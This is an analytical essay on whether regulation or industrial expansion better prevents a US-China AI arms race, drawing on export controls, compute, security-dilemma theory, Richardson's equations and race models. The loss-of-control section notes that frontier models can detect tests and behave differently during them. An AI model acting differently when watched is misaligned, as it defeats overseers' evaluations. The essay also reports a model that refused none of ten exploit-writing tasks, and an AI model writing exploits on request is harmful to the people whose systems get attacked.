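# Regulation or industrial expansion: which better prevents an AI arms race among major powers?

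## The question, the powers involved and the policies compared

In an arms race, rival states build up military power faster than they otherwise would because each is reacting to the other. Officials and analysts now use the phrase for artificial intelligence (AI), usually with the United States and China in mind. Much of what they describe is better called an "AI race", a wider contest between states for the lead in both civilian and military AI, which may or may not include an arms race. Private companies hold most of the key equipment. At the end of 2025, five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to the research group Epoch AI.

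Governments that fear an AI arms race have two broad options. They can restrain the technology through domestic rules, limits on trade or agreements with rivals. Or they can expand their industry, putting public money and political backing behind chips, data centres, energy and models until no rival can outmatch them or cut them off. Advocates of each policy say that it lowers the danger and that the other raises it. A state that restrains itself may fall behind a rival that does not, while expansion may frighten rivals into expanding too, which scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. Both worries can be right at once, and much depends on the specific measures a government adopts.

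### Three meanings of regulation, three aims of expansion

People in this debate use "regulation" for measures that bind different parties. Domestic regulation means binding rules that a state sets for those who build or use AI within its jurisdiction. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for AI systems according to the risks they pose. Such rules do not necessarily cover the military. Csernatoni (2025) points out in *The EU's AI Power Play* that article 2 of the Act excludes national-security uses. Even full compliance with the Act therefore might not slow any weapons programme.

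Export controls are legal limits on selling technology, or giving access to it, to foreign parties. They are meant to slow other countries while leaving a state's own firms free to build. The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. China, in turn, restricts exports of rare earths, metals that the electronics industry needs. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) recounts that in 2025 China extended its licensing rules to foreign-made products containing even traces of Chinese material.

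Agreements between rivals, finally, bind both sides. They depend on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping its promise.

Many politicians favour one of these policies and oppose the others. Someone who wants no new rules for American laboratories, for example, may want very strict rules on chip sales to China. A policy can also affect people it was not aimed at. On 13 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce gave the American AI company Anthropic ninety minutes' notice to limit two of its most capable models to US citizens. García-Herrero and Dutta report that Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide rather than set up the necessary checks in that time, so Americans lost access too.

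"Industrial expansion" is an equally loose term. It means public and state-backed investment to enlarge a country's own AI capacity, and a government may pursue it to stay ahead of everyone (dominance), to keep level with a rival (parity), or only to make sure that nobody can shut down its hospitals and ministries (independence). A state that wants dominance or parity must keep matching whatever its rival builds, while one that wants independence can stop at a level that doesn't depend on its rival's spending. García-Herrero and Dutta would have middle-sized powers pool only enough computing power to keep critical services running through a cut-off and to give them a position to bargain from. Even independence can be expensive. Csernatoni cites an estimate by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, that complete European digital independence would cost €300 billion over ten years.

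Parity and independence can also conflict, as China found in 2026. Washington had agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chip there again. By then, according to the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic designs instead, chiefly those of the technology company Huawei. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's best chip of 2026 has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022 and is older than the H200. China was giving up some computing power for now in return for a supply that Washington could not stop. A rival sees only new factories and data centres, which would look much the same under any of the three aims.

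### Compute, frontier AI and dual use

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. It has become the input that governments compete for because the best models need so much of it. Training the model behind ChatGPT in 2023 took roughly 25,000 graphics processors, the type of chip on which most AI runs, and *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites expert estimates that the number could reach the millions by 2030. *Compute Forecast* (2026), from Europe 2031, a scenario project on Europe's future, calls compute one of the world's most important strategic resources because it increasingly decides who can build advanced systems and who can deploy them at scale. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so even the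 United States depends on an island that Beijing claims.

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, and the frontier moves fast. The Chinese company Z.ai released a model called GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing office for AI, rates the model's overall capabilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind the frontier when it came out.

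The same tests illustrate dual use, meaning that a technology has both civilian and military uses. CAISI had GLM-5.2 translate programs between programming languages, answer science questions and solve competition mathematics problems. It also gave the model ten tasks in writing exploits, programs that use a flaw in other software to break into it, and the model refused none of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that a successor, GLM-5.3, created working attacks from security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet shipped to users, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it take largely the same skill. No factory inspection could separate military copies of such a model from civilian ones, because the copies are identical.

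AI is harder to count and contain than missiles, partly because a trained model is a file rather than a physical object with one purpose. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, publishing the numbers a model learned in training so that anyone can download and run it. The developer cannot recall the model afterwards. CAISI notes that users who run such a model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, however strong. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute on "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Keeping the best models closed delays the spread of their abilities only briefly. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and by six to seven months in hacking ability.

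Compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, according to work by Sastry, Heim and colleagues that García-Herrero and Dutta cite, because outsiders can detect it, measure it and deny it to others. Large data centres can be assessed from outside to some extent. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, one analyst puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of that of the largest American one. Scattered chips are harder to track. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025, and its middle value of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute China has. That much uncertainty would make a treaty limiting compute hard to enforce, and even a complete count of chips would not show what they were computing.

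### The three powers in late 2026

American companies make the strongest models, but their lead is short and varies by test. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of coding in a public ranking. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on another evaluator's index that July to ninth by mid-September, after a round of new American releases, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. British and American government testers also found it well below the latest frontier models at hacking tasks, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

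Most estimates of the gap fall between four and nine months. CAISI (2026) put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind in April. Volz and Metz's *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (2026), a New York Times article from September, gives around six months as the usual Western view. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months. The state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a performance gap of around 3 percent, which sounds far smaller, but a percentage depends heavily on which tests are included. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a set of school-competition mathematics problems, against 99.5 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but 41.7 against 80.1 on a private test of rewriting software. Because easy tests hide the gap,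 the estimates in months are the safer guide, and half a year is a fair reading of them.

The American lead in chips is much larger. Epoch AI traces 72 percent of the AI compute that buyers have acquired since 2022 to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Csernatoni describes the US domestic agenda as deregulatory and market-driven, but Washington keeps adding export restrictions. The Commerce Department added one on remote access in November 2026, according to the commentary *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

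China has fewer chips than the United States but more competing AI companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) compares three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. The Chinese state directs investment to favoured firms while regulating through data laws and political oversight of generative AI. Its leaders want faster development and technological self-reliance, and also speak of controlling risks. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as examples of AI that makes it easier to find software weaknesses and turn them into weapons.

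The European Union has the most complete AI rules but the least industry to apply them to. García-Herrero and Dutta call this "rules without infrastructure". Csernatoni reports that in 2025 Amazon, Google and Microsoft held nearly 70 percent of the European cloud market, where companies rent computing power, while the largest European provider held 2 percent. The rules are also still changing. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the Act applies only in part and will not take full effect until 2028. In June 2026, Parliament adopted amendments in the name of simplification and competitiveness. The legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act asks too much of developers, calls the changes mostly cosmetic in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says the EU has only gained time.

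### The main answers

Five answers recur in the debate. Governments mix them freely, and the United States currently pursues at least two.

The US government's declared aim is to win the AI race. The Trump administration's America's AI Action Plan stresses building infrastructure at home, and NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI, describes CAISI's work as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". On this view, the race is under way whether or not anyone wants it, and who leads it matters most.

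The European Union took a different approach with the AI Act, which uses rules to restrain the technology. The Act's supporters expect its rules to spread beyond the EU, because global companies often find it cheaper to meet the strictest large market's standard everywhere than to build a separate product for each market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect.

Others would widen a lead in AI by denying the rival inputs such as chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping chip controls tight because three million H200s sold to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own industry could supply before 2028 or 2029.

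Csernatoni argues that Europe can regulate AI and still compete. She wants it to combine strict standards with investment, an aggressive industrial policy and common criteria for dual-use AI, partly to avert an arms race. García-Herrero and Dutta reach a similar conclusion by considering power politics. They argue that a state without its own computing capacity cannot enforce its rules.

The last answer is to negotiate limits with the rival. Chinese leaders have called for a global framework for governing AI. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, possible agreements on the pace of AI development drew more attention than Taiwan or tariffs, though Volz and Metz found that expectations of a serious accord were low. Two months later, as President Trump prepared to meet Xi again in China, PBS News' *A look at China's technology industry amid AI race with the U.S* (2026) still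 listed the AI race among the main pressure points between the two countries.

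## When competition becomes an arms race, and when a race is dangerous

Scholars of international relations define "arms race" more narrowly than politicians, who apply the term freely to AI. Most of these scholars doubt that AI competition as a whole qualifies.

### What counts as an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre tests AI against an unusually exact definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Wallace looked for "abnormal rates of growth" in the military spending of two or more states at the same time. The growth must come from their rivalry, not from domestic pressure such as a government's wish to keep its shipyards open. The states must also be roughly equal in strength, with foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other. Wallace took growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation,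 as normal. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, but most look for a build-up well above the usual rate. Classic cases include the naval contest between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the American and Soviet nuclear build-up.

A military that replaces old equipment is only modernising, even if it has a particular enemy in mind, so long as its spending grows at the usual rate. A technology race is a contest to develop or adopt a technology first, mostly in the civilian economy. It can matter more than an arms race. Scharre notes that between 1830 and 1890 Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per head, while Russia, which was slow to industrialise, raised its by 7 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land.

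In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("the dangerous image of the AI arms race"), Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) prefer to call competition over AI a "geopolitical innovation race". They analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU. The competitors in these papers are networks of companies, ministries and universities rather than the unified states of an arms race. Governments want growth and prestige from AI as well as security, and only occasionally describe it as a weapon. Cooperation could also leave everyone better off, though PEASEC, the researchers' own group, adds in its summary *Arms Race or Innovation Race* that governments rarely take the opportunity. The strategy papers that Schmid and her co-authors cite date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and Washington's broad chip controls of October 2022. Governments have probably grown more suspicious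 of one another since.

Scharre concluded that "there is no AI arms race." The United States and China arguably meet Wallace's conditions on rivalry and comparable strength, but not the one on spending. Bloomberg Government, a research service, found about $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, roughly 0.7 percent of the total. In a later interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at around 1 percent and spoke of an "adoption competition", which favours whichever military learns to use the technology best.

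Those figures give AI's share of the budget, whereas Wallace measured growth. The Pentagon's AI budget requests, a narrower count, rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is about 31 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, which is above Wallace's range. But when an item that makes up 1 percent of a budget grows by 31 percent, it adds only 0.3 percentage points to the growth of the whole. American military AI was growing at an arms-race rate, but from too small a base to make an arms race in Wallace's sense. An arms race would also require matching growth in China, and Scharre warns that military AI spending is hard to calculate because nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships.

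Scharre left out private investment because most of it does not go into weapons. CEPA's *AI and arms races*, from a Washington think tank, also argues that the leading AI companies are not building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the best measures of their success. This argument has weakened. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced AI spending of $650 billion for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. OpenAI opened its tools to military users in January 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons work a year later. Chatham House (2026) describes a boom in defence and dual-use technology that is blurring the line between civil and military. A rival therefore cannot assume that a new data centre will always be limited to civilian use.

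A narrower reply to Scharre, which he largely accepts, is that AI competition could include an arms race in military AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These scholars tend to reject "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many uses, but agree that it could include a military arms race. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races*, by Eslami, Vieira and colleagues, describes several overlapping military contests. Scharre worries about an arms race in speed, like the one biologists describe between predators and prey. If one side lets machines make battlefield decisions faster than humans can, the other may feel forced to do the same. Automated share trading has already produced "flash crashes" in this way, and regulators now halt trading when prices move too fast, but states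 have no regulator above them. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has declared that "speed wins" and that military AI "is going to be a race".

The term "arms race" therefore fits only parts of the AI race, such as automated weapons and perhaps hacking, if rivals build up these capabilities unusually fast in reaction to each other.

### The argument over the race narrative

Some critics doubt even the looser term and ask who gains from it. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, finds that since the mid-2010s mainly people acting for the industry have warned of a US-China AI arms race, usually to resist regulation. They used the warning against a federal data-protection law, a package of competition reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. More recently it has helped justify subsidies, public investment and export controls. According to a New Yorker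 report that Transformer recounts, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to match it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. One of the officials later concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

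Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI competition is not a race because it has no finish line. They say a state could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or frightening it into permanent submission. Any other lead would be temporary, because knowledge spreads. For example, OpenAI disclosed little about its methods when it released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where success depends on factories and practical know-how that rivals cannot easily copy.

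Whether any country can win an AI race for good depends largely on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If each generation of AI designed a much better one within weeks, a lead of a few months could become impossible to overcome. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the work AI agents already do in AI engineering may be an early stage of recursive self-improvement. Nobody can yet rule out either view, so governments are making policy without knowing whether a decisive lead is possible.

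Talk of a race can also start one, because each country's investment then looks like hostile intent to the other and gives it a reason to invest more.

### The security dilemma

That process is an example of the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. In Robert Jervis's standard account from 1978, many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure. Scharre cites Charles Glaser's point that making a rival less secure can help a state by deterring the rival from attacking. It becomes a problem when the rival responds. In the First World War, fears about French work on poison gas helped push Germany towards chemical weapons. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither army gained much.

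Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two things. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy or seize what the other side has than to protect one's own. The second is whether observers can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Together they give four possible situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
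|---|---|---|
| Defensive and offensive steps look alike | Most dangerous: any build-up is a threat, and waiting is risky | A dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe at once |
| Defensive and offensive steps look different | Peaceful states can show their intentions, and have some warning of aggression | Safest: a state can protect itself without alarming anyone |

AI does not fit a single category. Attackers seem to have the advantage in hacking for now, as GLM-5.3's attacks on unpatched copies of Firefox suggest. But defenders have the same tools and may catch up if they learn to install fixes faster. Rendall and colleagues also worry that AI could help states or terrorists invent biological weapons.

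Nuclear weapons have favoured the defender, because a country that can still retaliate after a surprise attack is very hard to defeat. AI might undermine this by finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence far better. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, devised them. Arbel and Tokson note that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks that a hacker could enter. Governments' beliefs about whether attacking first would work matter almost as much as whether it would. In 1914 Europe's generals expected quick victories for whoever attacked first, but got four years of trench warfare that favoured the defence. Rendall and colleagues think that an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could likewise make a government quick to launch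 an attack.

Jervis's other variable is whether states can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones, which is hard with AI. Outsiders cannot count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and the usual tests of those capabilities are imprecise. Models and data centres can also serve both civilian and military purposes, which hides what any one of them is for. A few steps are easier for rivals to interpret. Scharre recommends visibly funding safety research and testing, because this costs money and threatens nobody.

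### Spirals, deterrence and Richardson's equations

Jervis also described, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), two models of how hostility grows. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. Each knows its own intentions are peaceful, assumes the other knows this too, and so mistakes the other's defences for preparations to attack. Threats then provoke arming and more threats, and the remedy is restraint and reassurance. The usual example is the outbreak of war in 1914. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and is looking for weakness. Concessions encourage it, as they encouraged Hitler in the 1930s, and the remedy is strength. Because the two models call for opposite policies, a government that picks the wrong one makes the hostility worse.

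Both models appear in the debate over AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) relies on something close to deterrence. The company, which sells AI and has a stake in the outcome, calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, because AI could soon alter the balance of power between nations. Rendall and colleagues fear a spiral, in which Washington provokes Beijing into a contest it has not yet entered. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The claim that China won't slow down treats its behaviour as fixed, whereas in a spiral that behaviour depends partly on what America does.

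Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who drove an ambulance in the First World War, put the spiral into mathematics. He let x and y stand for two countries' levels of arms, and described how each changes over time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The terms ky and lx represent each country's reaction to the other's arms, so k and l measure fear. The terms ax and by represent how the cost and weariness of keeping its own arms slow a country's buildup. The constants g and h represent lasting grievances or ambitions, which would lead a country to arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

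Suppose a = b = 1, g = h = 1 and k = l = 0.5. The two countries are identical, so both settle where 0.5x − x + 1 = 0, which gives x = 2. Below 2 they build, and above 2 cost makes them cut back. If k and l rise to 1.2 and the two countries are level, each country's arms change at the rate 1.2x − x + 1, or 0.2x + 1. This rate is always positive and grows with x, so the build-up never stops. If both start from zero and time is measured in years, each has 8.6 units after five years and 32 after ten. If one country starts ahead, its lead shrinks while both totals climb. In general, the race settles if ab is greater than kl, meaning that the drag of cost outweighs fear.

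The equations can also show what happens when only one side changes its behaviour:

| Case (a = b = 1, g = h = 1) | k | l | Where x and y end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both react mildly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 and 2 |
| Both react strongly | 1.2 | 1.2 | No limit |
| Only the first country restrains itself | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.75 and 5.5 |
| The second backs down when it faces strength | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.2 and 0.4 |

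In the third case, one country's restraint is enough to end the escalation, but that country finishes with about two-thirds of its rival's arms. Whether this is safe depends on Jervis's first variable, since a smaller force may be enough where defence has the advantage. The last case represents the deterrence model. It changes the sign of l, so the second country arms less when it faces a stronger opponent, and the first country's strength helps lower arms levels on both sides. The numbers are invented, and real governments do not react so mechanically, but the cases show how much of the dispute depends on one quantity, the rival's response, which nobody can observe in advance.

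Uncertainty can make a race worse, because a government that overestimates its rival's arms by a factor of two will behave as if its own k were twice as large. If both sides in the mild case made that error, k and l would effectively rise from 0.5 to 1, which is enough for growth without limit. Uncertainty about AI chips is large, with estimates of the number smuggled into China through 2025 differing by a factor of more than five.

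### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a race to superintelligence could end badly. One is that the United States might lose, since at most one party can win. If Washington turned a loose rivalry into an all-out contest and then lost, it would have brought about the outcome it most feared. A monopoly on superintelligence could also endanger the winner's own citizens, because their government might use it against them.

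War is the next danger. An AI race could shorten the time leaders have to think in a crisis and tempt weaker nuclear powers to automate launch decisions. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system came close to this decades ago, though several governments have recently promised to keep humans in charge. Because neither side can measure the other's AI, both might expect to win a war. A state that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack to prevent it, or at least threaten to sabotage the rival's projects.

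It might not go that far, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed country would be extremely risky. But in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted a real risk of nuclear war over a threatened shift in the balance of power. The United States and China might also fight over Taiwan, whose chip factories make control of the island more important.

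The third danger, loss of control over AI itself, has no precedent in earlier arms races. Developers train AI systems largely by rewarding their behaviour, without knowing what causes it. A system can therefore behave well in training for reasons that make it behave differently afterwards. Frontier models can often detect tests, and sometimes behave differently during them. Alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, takes time and staff, and a race leaves less of both. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to share safety findings. With many developers, the least cautious may determine the outcome for everyone. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

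Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the evidence for this danger is indirect. The effect of haste on safety is much better documented. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft whose tilting rotors let it take off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem. In April 2000, that problem caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The pressure came from a funding deadline, not from a foreign rival about to field its own version.

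Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that fear of losing control of AI is a reason to race harder, because a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety, while countries in a close race cannot. Rendall and colleagues reply that this would work only if China accepted American dominance without a fight and Washington used its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. The second objection seems stronger to me, and it applies to any leader, including Chinese leaders.

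Officials who mainly fear being overtaken will want to hurry, while those who mainly fear losing control of a superintelligence will want to slow down, even at the risk of coming second, because losing control would be as bad for the winner as for the loser.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

If China is already racing to build superintelligence, American restraint might only let it get there first, but if it isn't, an American rush to win the race could start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) concluded in *Against racing to AGI* that no such race was under way. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, argued the same in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025). Elsewhere he attributes the claim that China is seeking lasting dominance through superintelligence almost entirely to "US-associated actors".

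China's official plans support his view. The AI+ Initiative, the country's main AI blueprint, is about spreading AI through industry, and Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one programme, which a serious state-led attempt to build AGI would require. It also prefers Huawei's chips to faster ones from Nvidia, which fits a search for independence better than a rush to AGI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US Congress in April that Chinese policymakers want a powerful general-purpose technology rather than AGI.

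Brookings names the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions to the general lack of interest in AGI, and evidence from 2026 suggests that other Chinese companies are taking it more seriously. *Trump on superintelligence*, a November blog post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that these companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in July a Chinese academic used that phrase to describe the contest with the United States and warned that falling behind could weaken China's position over Taiwan. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten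 human survival, but did not call for slowing down.

Public evidence suggests that the Chinese state wants to lead in applied AI and be self-sufficient, and that it is not running a crash programme for superintelligence, though some Chinese companies are moving in that direction. A secret programme is possible, but one large enough to matter would need far more chips than China has. The shortage also gives reason to doubt that China is holding back by choice. Its leaders have good reason not to rely entirely on scale while chips are scarce, even if they would like to, and they might choose differently once they had enough.

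### Four tests for a policy

Nobody can be sure of China's motives, so a sensible policy should do some good under both the spiral model and the deterrence model. Four questions help to judge whether it does.

- Does it lower the rival's fear? In Richardson's equations a single cut in arms wears off, while a lasting fall in k or l changes where the race ends.
- Does it lower the reward for rushing? Even a state that feels safe may hurry if it expects the first to finish to take everything.
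- Can the rival check it? Restraint that the other side cannot see does little to calm it, and with AI much is hard to see.
- Does it hold up if the rival does not reciprocate? A policy that leaves a state exposed will not survive long in domestic politics, and if the rival is aggressive it shouldn't.

A policy can do well on most of these and still have limited effect. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Safer Soviet weapons made Americans safer too. Soviet engineers could judge the idea for themselves, and the United States lost little if they ignored it. But sharing the information did not reduce the reward for building more missiles. Hatz also cites research by Jeffrey Ding on nuclear cooperation, which found that sharing more complex safety methods took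 close technical contact and a good deal of trust, because each side risked exposing its secrets. Methods for controlling advanced AI may well be similarly hard to share, since explaining how a safeguard works can reveal how the model works.

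## What models and experiments show about leads, rules and risk

Richardson's equations describe how rivals react to each other's arms, but they don't explain why anyone would react that way. Game theory starts from what each side wants. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Researchers have used it to work out when cutting corners on AI benefits a player, and whether a longer lead, equal capacity or a shared rule would change that. Their answers differ mostly because they assume different things about what rivals can see and how they can respond.

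### Trading safety for speed

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

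Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, enmity is 0.5, and both teams know all this. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could overtake by dropping its own to just under 0.4. The follower would do so, because a 40 percent chance of a safe win is worth 0.4 to it, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5). To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.4. The follower would then have to drop to 0.2 to get ahead, which is worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). The leader therefore stays at 0.4 and wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. In general, when teams know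 each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the nearest rival divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

That lead tends to shrink as more teams join. The table shows the chance of disaster when teams' capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
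|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More rivals and more enmity both raise the danger. Letting capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that skill counts for more, has the same effect as halving enmity. Knowledge raises the danger too, a result that the abstract of *Racing to the precipice* calls surprising. Teams that find out they are almost level cut their precautions to almost nothing. EA Forum's *AI race* calls this an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. Using a similar model, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that disclosure can also reduce the danger, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less.

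In the model, a policy of widening the lead improves safety only if it increases the lead proportionally more than it increases enmity. Doubling the lead in the example from 0.2 to 0.4, with enmity unchanged at 0.5, would double the winner's safety level to 0.8. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead lets a country be careful. But if the build-up that produced the lead also doubled enmity to 1, the safety level would stay at 0.4.

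Equal capacity gives the worst result in this model, because two teams that know they are exactly level take no precautions. A rule that binds both teams gives the best result. A formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities an expected payoff of 0.17 each from racing. If both had to take every precaution, each could expect 0.5. But the model can't show whether a lead or a rule would last, because the teams choose only once, nobody can cheat on a rule, and the follower cannot sabotage the leader.

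### Two countries and a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask whether two superpowers might each choose to pause work on superintelligence out of pure self-interest. Each country either races or pauses, and the outcome depends on five quantities:

- The frontrunner's advantage, Δ, combines computing power, research progress and wealth. It is 0 between equals.
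- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how hard the outcome is to predict. When σ is small, even a slight advantage makes victory almost certain.
- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner keeps control of its superintelligence. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racer that wins runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does.
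- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both countries, whoever caused it. It can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be far worse than defeat.

If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A country that races alone gains an advantage of (1 − s)/σ.

Take two equal rivals, with σ = 0.15. The boost is 0.15/0.15, or 1, which lifts the chance of winning from 50 percent to about 73 percent. Whether that is worth the added risk depends on the payoffs:

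Both pause: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − W) = 1 − 0.5W

Race alone: 0.73 × (0.85 − 0.15C) + 0.27 × (1 − W) = 0.89 − 0.11C − 0.27W

A country is better off racing alone than pausing when W is greater than about 0.47 × (1 + C). If the rival is already racing, a country that pauses wins only 27 percent of the time and is still exposed to the rival's accidents. Racing is then the better choice at a much lower W, above about 0.21 × (1 + C).

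| Cost of losing control (C) | Racing pays against a rival that pauses if W is above | Racing pays against a rival that races if W is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no worse than total defeat) | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 2 | Never | 0.62 |
| 4 | Never | Never |

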